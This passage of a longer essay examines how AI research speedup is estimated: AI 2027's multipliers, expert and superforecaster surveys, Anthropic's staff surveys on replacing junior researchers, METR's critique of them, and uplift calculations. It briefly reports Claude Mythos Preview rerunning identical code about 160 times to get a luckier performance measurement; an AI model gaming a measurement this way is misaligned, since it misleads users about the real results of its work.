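One estimate started from the five interviews about the 30 copies. The average answer was a speedup of about 5 times, calculated on a logarithmic scale so that the answer of 20 didn't dominate. This was doubled because the interviews were about overall progress and the estimate was for algorithmic progress only. Multiplying by a further 2.5, because the imagined system would copy the best researcher instead of everyone, gave a speedup of about 24 times.

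The other method started by imagining people who think 30 times as fast but have the same computers, and so have a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thinking. Informal polls had led Kokotajlo and Lifland to guess that a company with a tenth of its compute would progress at 40% of its normal speed. They extended this to 22% for a thirtieth of the compute, which made progress about 7 times as fast as normal (30 × 0.22). (Their formula gives 26%, which would make it nearly 8 times.) They multiplied by 3 for the larger number of workers and by 2.5 for their higher quality, then roughly halved the result for their lack of diversity, which gave 26 times the normal speed.

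The authors were surprised that the two methods agreed, and they settled on a speedup of 25. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both methods contain the same factor of 2.5. To estimate it, the authors asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person rather than the median one. The median answer was 6.25. Because actual staff vary in ability, the authors assumed that copying the best would bring half of this gain in proportional terms, which is the square root of 6.25, or 2.5. If the right factor were 1.25, both methods would give about 12 or 13 and would still agree.

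The two highest multipliers depend even more on those eight friends' answers. For the quality of people's research judgement alone, their median answer was 3.25. The superintelligent researcher is defined as two such steps above the best human, and 3.25 squared is about 10, so the multiplier rises from 25 to 250. An answer of 2 would have raised it to only 100. A further factor of 8, which the authors call a rough estimate, brings the multiplier to 2,000. The friends had compared human colleagues with each other and were not asked about a machine beyond the human range.

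In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" and is highly uncertain. They said relying on intuition was unavoidable because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate from. That seems right, and they had been unusually open about their reasoning. But a reader who sees "250" in a table may not realise that it comes from only a few people's guesses.

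### When the forecasters reconsidered

The same month, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the old calculations. At the new model's median settings, the superhuman coder arrives in late 2031, up to five years later than in the old model. The team says better modelling changed its views more than new evidence about AI did.

Much of the change concerned how far AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The old model estimated the speedup from systems between today's AI and the superhuman coder by assuming that a system halfway there, on a logarithmic scale of compute, would bring half of the proportional gain. If today's AI multiplies the speed of research by 1.1 and the superhuman coder multiplies it by 5, the halfway system multiplies it by the square root of 1.1 × 5, or about 2.3. The new model gives lower values for these intermediate systems. AI Futures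 Project attributes about half of the difference to a bug in the old calculation and the rest to an overly optimistic method. The old model had also ignored the compute that experiments need, which most of the five interviewees had named as a bottleneck in 2024.

This is one of the clearer cases of a considered answer replacing a first one, because the team can say what was wrong with the first. Intuition still plays a part in the forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo reports that the model conflicts with his sense of where things are heading, but he mostly goes with the model because he thinks his intuition is probably wrong. Eli Lifland adds time for mistakes nobody has found yet. He did the same with the old model and is glad he did.

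The multiplier also has a new name in the new model, "uplift". Researchers often use that word for the gain to an individual worker, so the two quantities are easier to confuse.

### Twenty percent, or five?

The multiplier should be easiest to estimate for existing systems, since people already use them. Starting in November 2024, Kokotajlo and Lifland sent a short written survey to four researchers who had worked at leading AI companies. The researchers estimated that AI was speeding up their companies' algorithmic progress by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.2. Kokotajlo and Lifland later asked another researcher, who said 2.

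The *AI 2027* website nevertheless gave 1.05 for December 2024. Lifland thought the survey answers were probably too high because respondents underestimate how much of a gain in labour fails to translate into progress. He judged from their other answers that at least two of them hadn't understood the difference. An interviewer can ask whether respondents mean their own coding or the company's progress, but people filling in a written form have to notice the distinction themselves. Lifland said he would adjust the answers less if people had explained how they got from one quantity to the other.

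A critic who believed the true figure was closer to 2 worried that cutting 20% to 5% after seeing the answers could hide a real signal. Lifland couldn't say exactly how the two figures were related. He guessed that the team had estimated the website's numbers mostly independently, and the website also used a slightly different baseline.

Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of the correction. If a respondent wrote 1.2 but meant labour, and labour takes up half of the research process, the corrected multiplier is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/1.2), or about 1.09. To get down to 1.05, labour would have to take up less than 30%. A respondent who had already allowed for the difference needs no correction. So Lifland is probably right about the direction of the error, but confusion between the two quantities doesn't easily explain a cut to 1.05.

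### Six years of progress in two

In August 2025, METR (2025) published a pilot study it had run with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast. The experts had either done technical AI research or forecast AI progress. METR warns that these experts don't represent AI experts in general.

The study measured progress by *effective compute*, which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms, so that forecasters had a definition somebody could in principle check. If a new model uses twice as much compute as an old one, and its algorithms need only half as much compute to perform equally well, effective compute has grown fourfold. The study asked forecasters whether effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the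 six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. The organisers then asked them to suppose that AI would do better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, but the experts' rose only to 20.5%.

So the superforecasters were the ones who changed their answer, and their low first answer seems to have come mainly from doubting that AI would become that capable in time. Once they supposed that it would, they expected about the same effect on progress as the experts did. A single person who gave both superforecaster medians could assign the capability at most a 44% chance of arriving (8% divided by 18%).

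In another condition, the forecasters supposed that AI would beat human scores on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day. Their estimates hardly changed. Many expected this to happen by 2027 anyway, and some didn't think such short tasks captured much of AI research. The small change makes it less likely that people simply raise their estimates whenever an organiser describes an impressive AI.

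The experts' steadiness is harder to interpret. Someone who says 20% overall and 20.5% given the capability must either be almost sure that the capability is coming or think it makes almost no difference. If she gives the capability a 50% chance, for example, her forecast without it must be 19.5%. The medians can also stay steady when individual experts move in opposite directions. But the experts did respond to a stronger condition, and thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Perhaps they saw a large gap between completing month-long projects and doing a researcher's whole job. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical even under the stronger condition.

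The five interviewees all expected progress to speed up, but the pilot's question required much more than that, so a forecaster could expect AI to transform research and still give an estimate near 20%. If half of the usual growth comes from computing power and that half continues as before, algorithmic progress has to become five times as fast for total growth to triple. The deadline is also tight. If the two years have to end before 2029 and AI reaches the required level only at the end of 2027, the first year brings one year's worth of progress and the second has to bring five.

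The experts and superforecasters still disagreed about the effects on society when they supposed that progress would be faster. METR asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a halving or doubling of the world's energy consumption in one year. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for each event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they supposed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on this. The two groups were therefore imagining different situations under the same supposition, as also happened in the institute's eight-week debate.

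With 18 participants, whose answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude, one more participant could shift these medians. The same pattern is weaker in the larger LEAP panel. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, experts and superforecasters mostly expect similar progress, and where they differ, the experts tend to expect more.

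### Do today's coding tools help or mislead?

Almost everyone who answers these questions now uses AI to write code. According to *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, some observers see AI's growing role at the leading companies as evidence that full automation is on the way, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software.

People who trust this experience can argue that it is directly relevant. A researcher who uses the tools daily knows which tasks she has handed over, what she still has to check and how long she waits for results, and an estimate of the multiplier depends on all three. Epoch AI, a research organisation that had also interviewed AI researchers, found that coding and debugging take up more of a project than forming hypotheses and planning. That suggests the tools are improving at a large part of the job. Researchers at AI companies have also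 watched the tools overcome limitations that outsiders thought were permanent. More than 1,200 employees of such companies have since signed a statement that their employers "could be close to automating AI research", according to the newsletter The Attack Surface.

The first objection is that people may misjudge how much a tool helps them. In a forum discussion started by a user called wunan, one sceptic dismissed high self-reported gains because developers in a trial had overestimated how much AI sped up their work. Another commenter replied that many of those developers were using the tool for the first time. Even an accurate report covers only labour, and it covers the parts of the job that AI took over first. Those may be the easiest parts, so the report is weak evidence of whether AI will learn to choose good experiments.

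Experience can also mislead someone who measures it perfectly. Suppose AI makes every task it takes over ten times faster:

| Share of the work AI has taken over | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 |
| 50% | 1.8 |
| 80% | 3.6 |
| 90% | 5.3 |
| 100% | 10 |

Automating the first half of the work adds 0.8 to the speed-up multiplier, and automating the last tenth adds 4.7. A researcher who has seen AI take over a fifth of her work has experienced a speed-up of 1.2. If she extrapolates linearly, she will expect a speed-up of slightly more than 2 when AI does everything. Her estimate would look exactly like insufficient adjustment from a familiar anchor, even though her only mistake was to assume a linear relationship. But if experiments take up 20% of the process and nothing can shorten them, the speed-up can't exceed 3.6, and an enthusiast who relies on the bottom row of the table will overestimate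 it by a factof almost three.

Experience with current tools is useful for estimating which parts of research AI can speed up, but it is a poor guide to how much faster research would go overall. An interviewer could therefore ask researchers to first divide up their working time, then say which parts a hypothetical system would speed up, and only then estimate the overall speedup. If that estimate didn't match a researcher's answers about the parts, the two could discuss why.

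Kokotajlo would like a high-quality study of coding uplift every six months, so that forecasters could extend the trend instead of guessing. Such studies would replace people's impressions of their own speed with measurements. Forecasters would still have to work out how much the coding uplift speeds up research.

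## Could this model replace a junior researcher? Anthropic's staff surveys

In early 2026, Anthropic asked its staff whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of modest improvements to its tools and its *scaffolding*, the software around a model that feeds it instructions and lets it act. Staff already had the model and only had to imagine the improvements, whereas researchers who imagine 30 AI copies of every colleague are thinking about a system that may be years away.

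The respondents already knew the model and the work their junior colleagues do, so they had much less to imagine than experts who are asked about criminals using a theoretical LLM. They still had to imagine the scaffolding, which can make a large difference. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, an experimental scaffold more than doubled the model's performance on one test of AI research skills.

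To count as a replacement, the model would have to do all the work of a remote junior researcher, including long projects and collaboration with colleagues. Doing most of the short tasks wouldn't be enough.

### What depended on the answer

Anthropic had hoped to settle such questions with benchmarks. A model that fails research tasks lasting a few hours clearly can't hold down a research job. But Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the scores that Anthropic had set for this easy way of ruling it out, so the company fell back on general impressions and a survey of 16 employees. (Anthropic had also surveyed staff about the previous model, Opus 4.5.)

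If the answer had been yes, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards a model needs, would have required the company to identify the main risks from models that pursue goals nobody intended and explain in writing how it had reduced them to an acceptable level. Anthropic had already promised such reports for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it wouldn't have to depend on a subjective judgement like this one.

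Anthropic relied more on the survey in its Risk Report of February 2026, which put the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field at "very low". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) sets out the argument in two steps. First, Opus 4.6 can't easily do the jobs of Anthropic's entry-level researchers, so it isn't close to automating AI research. Second, AI research is the field Anthropic understands best and treats as an early warning for others, so the model shouldn't be close to automating those either. METR thinks the second step is probably right but wants to see an argument for it. The first step rests mainly on the survey.

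### Eleven noes and five conversations

The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in" replacement for an L4, an entry-level researcher, within three months. Eleven of the 16 people chose the lowest answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

Anthropic then sent direct messages to only those five. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or were more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. The Risk Report therefore stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

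The two explanations deserve different weight. If someone took "replace a junior researcher" to mean "write most of a junior researcher's code", she had answered a different question, and clarifying the question improved the data. If she understood the question but became more doubtful when a colleague asked about it, her second answer was a considered one and may well be better than her first, but the other eleven never had the same chance to reconsider. Anthropic's summary doesn't say how many of the five belong in each group.

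Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had decided that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR considered the Risk Report's "none" inaccurate and suggested saying instead that one participant did not directly answer and that the other 15, after the follow-up, put the chance below 50%. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

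Even the corrected version is compatible with a good deal of worry. If all 15 people thought there was a 45% chance that the model would qualify, none of them would "believe" that it would, but they would all think it nearly as likely as not. Anthropic also mentions that some respondents thought Opus 4.6 would already qualify with "sufficiently powerful" scaffolding and tools, so the answers depended a lot on what each person counted as modest.

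### METR's objections

METR calls the width of the lowest option a significant problem, because an answer that covers everything from 0% to 50% can't show that a risk is very low. METR also doubts that people can judge how AI affects their own work, having seen developers misjudge it in a trial. It is especially sceptical of people's guesses about how much a model they have barely used could do with better tools.

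METR treats the wording as a minor issue. Anthropic had titled the form "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and opened it with a statement in bold that the answers would help rule in or rule out ASL-4, the next level of safeguards, so respondents knew what a yes might lead to. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", which METR thinks could anchor people towards underrating the model.

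METR also lists the small sample as a minor issue. If one in six of Anthropic's researchers thought Opus 4.6 would qualify, a random group of 16 would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes a harsher reaction from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who didn't expect the model to be dangerous but thought the evidence looked flimsy, with clear potential for groupthink and for professional and social pressure. An employee might understate the model's abilities to avoid holding up a release, but she might also overstate them because she is proud of the model and inclined to believe in fast progress.

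METR's last minor concern was that people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a follow-up conversation than on a form. It had seen only summaries of the conversations, and these gave it no reason to suspect strong pressure. But the selective follow-up may deserve more weight than METR gave it, because it biases the count even if nobody feels pressured.

### Checking only the yeses

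Suppose 4 of 16 people think the model would qualify, and each person has a 20% chance of giving the wrong answer, perhaps after misreading the question. The expected number of yeses is

4 × 0.8 + 12 × 0.2 = 3.2 + 2.4 = 5.6

An interviewer now talks to everyone who said yes, without pressuring anyone. She finds and removes the 2.4 mistaken yeses, which leaves 3.2. The count is still missing the 0.8 people who think the model would qualify but chose "unlikely", because nobody contacts them. If she talked to all 16 people, the count would return to 4.

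In this example, the one-sided check still helps. The first count was 1.6 too high, and the new one is only 0.8 too low. When few people hold a view, most of the mistakes are yes answers from people who don't hold it, and checking the yes answers catches them. The benefit disappears once more than a third of the group holds the view. If 7 of the 16 do, the first count is 7.4, which is nearly right, and the one-sided check lowers it to 5.6. The procedure therefore becomes less accurate as models improve and more of the staff really think a model could replace a junior researcher.

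No clear yes survived the follow-up at Anthropic, and wrong answers alone can't easily explain that. If four people had held the view, all four would have had to give the wrong answer at first, and the chance of that is 0.2⁴, or about one in 600. Either hardly anyone held the view, or the conversations changed people's minds. If each person who sincerely says yes has a 50% chance of changing their answer during the conversation, the chance that none of the four still says yes afterwards rises to about 13%.

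Anthropic could have avoided the problem by sending eleven more messages. In a larger survey, it could contact a few randomly chosen people from each side. It would also help if the interviewer didn't know what each person had answered, since it's hard to ask a neutral question when you know which answer needs explaining.

### Agreeing for other reasons

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. By the time it finished its review in late April, Opus 4.6 had been public for months, and nobody had credibly reported that it was automating any dangerous field of research. METR's own evaluations pointed the same way. Anthropic also shared private information about how staff used the model and the mistakes it made, which METR found useful but not sufficient. With only the evidence in the original Risk Report, METR says it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. (Anthropic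 had the right to veto the review but let METR publish it without redactions.)

METR also questioned whether replacing people is the right question. If AI did all the coding, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could speed up enormously. A model that did all that work might still fail as a drop-in replacement for a junior researcher because it couldn't decide what to work on next.

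METR proposes that Anthropic add an option such as "very unlikely" for chances below 1%, or let people enter any percentage. It also recommends using neutral wording, asking more people, and reporting how long respondents had used the model and what kind of access they had. Finally, it recommends tracking measures that don't depend on opinion, such as how quickly algorithms become more efficient and how much the company spends on each input to its research.

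### Mythos Preview, without a follow-up

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a limited group of partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model it had decided not to release publicly. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports a survey of 18 Anthropic employees. One thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that a clarifying dialogue would lower these numbers, as it had for Opus 4.6, but Anthropic didn't hold one this time.

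Readers can at least see the first answers unaltered. But the expected fall in the numbers is a weak reason to discount those answers. In the earlier follow-up, Anthropic talked only to people who had given high answers, so the numbers could hardly have risen.

Five of 16 people gave a worrying first answer about Opus 4.6, and five of 18 did so about Mythos Preview, which Anthropic describes as a striking leap. The groups are too small to show a trend, and the questions may have differed. Still, if first answers closely tracked capability, we would expect a larger share of worrying answers about Mythos Preview. People may judge each new model by higher standards, or the skills it lacks for a job may not be the ones that had improved most. The second explanation fits the weaknesses that staff reported, which included managing a vague task for a week, understanding the organisation's priorities,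 and checking its own work.

Anthropic published some examples of these weaknesses. In one, a user asked Mythos Preview to make some code run faster. After optimising it, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to try to get a better measurement by chance. A manager would be alarmed if a junior colleague did this. But reading only about the model's failures encourages the same one-sided recall that makes an anchor hard to escape. A fair comparison would also require examples of junior researchers' failures.

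By this point Anthropic relied mainly on what it had seen in daily use, as judged by its Responsible Scaling Officer, rather than on the survey. It admitted that the basis for this judgement was hard to show outsiders. It had also changed the threshold. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerates progress, for instance by doubling its pace. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold, but was less confident of this than for any earlier model. The public couldn't use Mythos Preview, so outsiders couldn't draw on months of public use as METR had with Opus 4.6.

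Some of Anthropic's other evidence also came from a one-sided check. In the first weeks of internal use, people made several claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic looked into each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than people had first thought or of a different kind. It acknowledges that its focus on positive claims creates some selection bias. The check would have missed any contribution that staff overlooked or credited to a colleague.

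Later system cards relied on the Mythos Preview results. According to the blogger thezvi in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the card for Claude Opus 4.7, published the same month, included an extended staff survey about Mythos Preview. Most respondents didn't expect it to fully replace a junior researcher. They gave it an almost 50/50 chance of managing vague week-long tasks and thought it would probably manage clearly scoped ones. These answers are more useful than a single verdict on replacement because they show which part of the job respondents doubted the model could do.

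In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reported no new survey. The model was less capable than Mythos Preview, so Anthropic carried over its earlier conclusions. That is reasonable, but any mistake in the April judgement carries over too. Anthropic added that it expected to rely more on direct measurements of how much AI speeds up researchers and research. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 again started by comparing the new model with an earlier one, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic judged at least as capable overall.

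### Four times as productive?

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also asked technical staff how much more productive the model made them, compared with having no AI at all. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4. (A geometric mean averages ratios, so answers of 2 and 8 average to 4 instead of 5.)

Anthropic took the figure seriously but expected a much smaller effect on overall progress, partly because experiments still need compute. It put the progress multiplier below 2 and estimated that reaching 2 would take roughly ten times as much uplift, or about 40-fold. If progress grows as a fixed power of uplift, that power is log 2 / log 40, or about 0.19. A fourfold uplift would then make progress about 1.3 times as fast (4^0.19).

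In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt disputes both the fourfold gain and the factor of 40. He first distinguishes three things "four times as productive" could mean. The first, which he calls *serial labour acceleration*, is that Anthropic is as well off as it would be without AI if everyone worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings. The second is that Anthropic is as well off as it would be with four times as many employees, which is worth much less. The third is that staff would need four times as long to do last week's work without AI, which could be worth even less.

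Suppose a researcher uses AI to do in 5 days what would have taken her 20 days by hand. She has worked four times as fast. But 12 of those 20 days would have been spent on extras, such as a handsome chart of the project, that she would never have made without AI. The work she would have done anyway takes 8 days by hand. Her real speedup is between 1.6 and 4 times, depending on how much the extras are worth, and she could honestly report 4.

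Greenblatt then works out what a fourfold serial acceleration would do. He models the speed of AI research as

(labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

where each quantity is a multiple of its usual level. With four times the labour and the same computing power, research goes about 2.15 times as fast. He attributes two-thirds of AI progress to this research and the other third to larger training runs, which don't speed up. Overall progress is then about 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or 1.75 times as fast, which is close to Anthropic's threshold of 2.

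He is unsure of the exponents, and they make a big difference. These are the results for the range he considers somewhat plausible:

| Exponent on labour | Speed of AI research | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 0.55 | 2.1 times | 1.8 times |
| 0.7 | 2.6 times | 2.1 times |

The lowest exponent gives about the same multiplier as Anthropic's figures imply, and the highest puts Mythos Preview over the threshold. So people who accept the staff's answer could still disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold.

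Greenblatt doesn't accept the answer. His own low-confidence guess is a serial acceleration of about 1.55, and he thinks well-informed Anthropic employees would also say something closer to 1.5 than to 4. By his formula, an acceleration of 1.55 makes overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. If he came to believe the acceleration was really fourfold, his median forecast for AI that can do an AI company's coding would move from four years away to about 1.3 years. Almost all of that change would come from concluding that AI is already further along than he had thought, rather than from expecting faster progress from now on.

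Greenblatt wants Anthropic to publish the exact question and how long people spent on it, and to say so if the survey was low-effort. METR asks for a larger sample, while Greenblatt would rather hear from a few employees who understand the different meanings of uplift than from a representative group. He seems to be right about the uplift question, because if people have different quantities in mind, asking more of them gives a more precise average of answers to different questions. A larger sample would help more with the question about replacing a junior researcher, which is easier to explain.

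### Counting code instead

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate uplift without asking anyone how productive they felt. He presents the result as his own opinion and says that others at METR disagree. He starts from Anthropic's report that, in the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024.

Kwa assumes that researchers spent about half of their time coding before AI and that AI speeds up nothing else. In a standard economic model, their total output then grows by

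8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

This is more than the doubling that Amdahl's law seems to allow, but the law assumes that researchers need coding and other work in fixed proportions. If they did, they would have no use for eight times as much code, and their code output could also at most double. So if the extra code is useful, it must partly replace other work, for example when a researcher tests ten ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to test.

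The estimate changes little if code replaces other work more or less easily than the model assumes, staying between about 2.75 and 2.9 across the range Kwa considers. If code replaces other work poorly, researchers shift a lot of their time from coding to other work, so AI must have made each hour of coding far more productive to yield eight times as much code. If code replaces other work well, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, and each hour needs only a modest speed-up.

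The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In an earlier METR trial, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task, so some of the extra code may be padding. People also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand, sometimes for fun. Kwa settles on an uplift of about 2.5, allowing for AI speeding up important code less than unimportant code, among other things. His colleague Nate Rush thinks that discounting padding and low-value code could reduce the eightfold increase to about 2.5-fold. The same formula then gives an uplift of 1.6, almost exactly Greenblatt's guess.

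We can also use Kwa's model to test the staff's fourfold answer. They gave it in March, and in the first quarter Anthropic's code output per person was 5.8 times its old level. In Kwa's model, that increase alone gives an uplift of about 2.4. To reach 4, AI would also have had to make everything besides coding about 2.8 times as fast. That seems unlikely given the weaknesses staff reported in the same AI model, including in research taste and managing vague tasks. More likely, many of them were describing how much faster their current tasks had become.

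Whether an uplift of 2.5 is alarming depends on how much uplift it would take to double the pace of progress. Kwa thinks about 3.5 would be enough, and that Anthropic could reach it in the next year or so, but he counts only the speed of research. Greenblatt includes the larger training runs and gets 5.3. He understands that the AI Futures Project's model requires about 8, and Anthropic's own estimate implies about 40. An uplift of 2.5 is most of the way to Kwa's threshold but a small fraction of Anthropic's. Another staff survey can't show which threshold is right, but Anthropic could help by publishing how it calculates progress from uplift.

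## When judgements met measurements

Anthropic has no measurement to check its staff's estimates against. We can now check some other judgements about AI, because a deadline has passed or somebody has run an experiment. Forecasts of AI's test scores have mostly been too low, while estimates of how much AI helps people with practical work have sometimes been far too high.

### Four surprises from 2022

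The persuasion tournament of 2022 asked 172 questions, and 38 of them now have known answers. Four of these concern tests of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to the results AI systems went on to achieve:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
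|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Experts gave the four outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters gave them 9.7%. Events with a 10% chance do happen, so one such result would prove little. Four are stronger evidence of poor forecasting, but weaker than four independent surprises would be, because each depended on AI getting better at reading and reasoning. Anyone who underestimated that would probably miss on all four.

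The same people expected too much of green technology. The median superforecaster thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert said $3.50. It cost $7.50. The superforecasters also expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and the experts expected 0.60 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. So they didn't underestimate technology in general. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and green technology, so their forecasts were closer on AI but further off on carbon capture and hydrogen.

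The two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simple rules that predicted either no change or a continuation of the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, but a forecast of no change would have been very inaccurate on the AI tests.

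### Enthusiasts forecast 2025

If anyone was going to overestimate AI, it should have been the 421 people who answered the AI Digest's survey about 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Most had some experience in AI, though usually five years or less. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened:

| End of 2025 | Starting value | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
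|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Slightly low |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, or 71.7% with o3 | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% | Almost exact |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
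| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | Too high |

(Two questions have two starting values because OpenAI announced its o3 model while people were still answering.)

These forecasts were fairly accurate, with some too high and others too low. The worst benchmark forecast was for Cybench, a hacking test, partly because many respondents wrongly expected AI developers to avoid publishing high scores for fear of scrutiny.

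The revenue question offers a rare chance to estimate the effect of a bad anchor. The survey's starting value of $4.7 billion used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, but the real total was about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting value. The same growth from the newer figure would have given a forecast of $21.8 billion, so the outdated anchor could explain about 40% of the shortfall. The rest came from revenue growing 4.8-fold in a year, which hardly anyone expected.

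Fewer than half of the respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Averaged over the seven questions, the ranges contained it about 77% of the time, though on revenue they did so only 58% of the time. That average is much better than the people in Tversky and Kahneman's article managed, but the respondents who gave ranges may have been the more careful ones.

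### Forecasts for 2026, beaten early

In late 2025 the LEAP panel forecast scores on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

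A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. The previous leaders had solved one each, and three different problems between them. A score of five out of 15 is compatible with a long-run success rate of about 12% to 62%, so it's a noisy measure of ability. But the panel had to forecast the best score. When many models take a short test, one of them will often score well by luck, so a forecaster who thought of this should have predicted a higher score.

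The panel's forecasts of task length became outdated even sooner. METR estimates how long a software task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model's success rate drops below 80%. The record stood at 1.5 hours when LEAP's survey opened on 20 April 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

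The experts expected the record to rise by 1.9 hours in eight months, and it rose by 1.6 hours in 18 days. Out-of-date information explains some of this difference, because Anthropic's partners were already using Mythos Preview in April, and the May measurement was of a model that already existed. The year isn't over, and the final record can only equal or exceed the May figure.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of AI progress with the forecasts of several groups, including his own as a member of the LEAP panel. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most and that AI experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it. Todd calls them only a little too optimistic, because what they predicted for the next six months took between six and 18. That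 seems generous, since at the upper end of that range the forecast was wrong by a factor of three, which is proportionally as bad as predicting 18 months for something that takes six.

Todd's forecasts were too low on two tests. One was FrontierMath, where he expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94% by September. His forecast of six hours for METR's measure looks about right, and his $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue may turn out too high. He and most other forecasters were also right that AI wouldn't have large effects on GDP or employment by now. Events have moved at 70–90% of the speed in the *AI 2027* scenario, but the scenario put the largest AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

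The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey thought AI wouldn't solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. An AI system seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take years. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

He chose which forecasts to discuss, and several depend on the same improvement in models, so his article isn't a random sample of predictions about AI. His explanation of his errors is more useful. In early 2025, AI had been improving faster for about a year, and he couldn't tell whether that would last or the older, slower trend would return, so he often forecast something halfway between. That was a sensible response to the uncertainty, but it was bound to look too slow if the faster trend continued, so a forecast that falls short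 of the outcome isn't necessarily a sign of anchoring.

### Can one error correct the next forecast?

When forecasts keep falling short, it is tempting to measure the shortfall on one question and scale up the others. Epoch AI's results allow a test. On OSWorld, forecasters expected the best score to rise from 24.5% to 60%, and it rose to 72.6%. They therefore expected

(60 − 24.5)/(72.6 − 24.5) ≈ 0.738

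or about 74% of the gain that occurred. This ratio can take the place of w in the correction for anchoring. For FrontierMath, where the score started at 2% and the forecast was 40%, the corrected forecast is

2 + (40 − 2)/0.738 ≈ 53.5%

The actual score was 40.7%. The correction turned an error of less than one point into an error of almost 13.

It does no better on most of the other benchmarks. For SWE-bench Verified, this table uses the starting value with o3:

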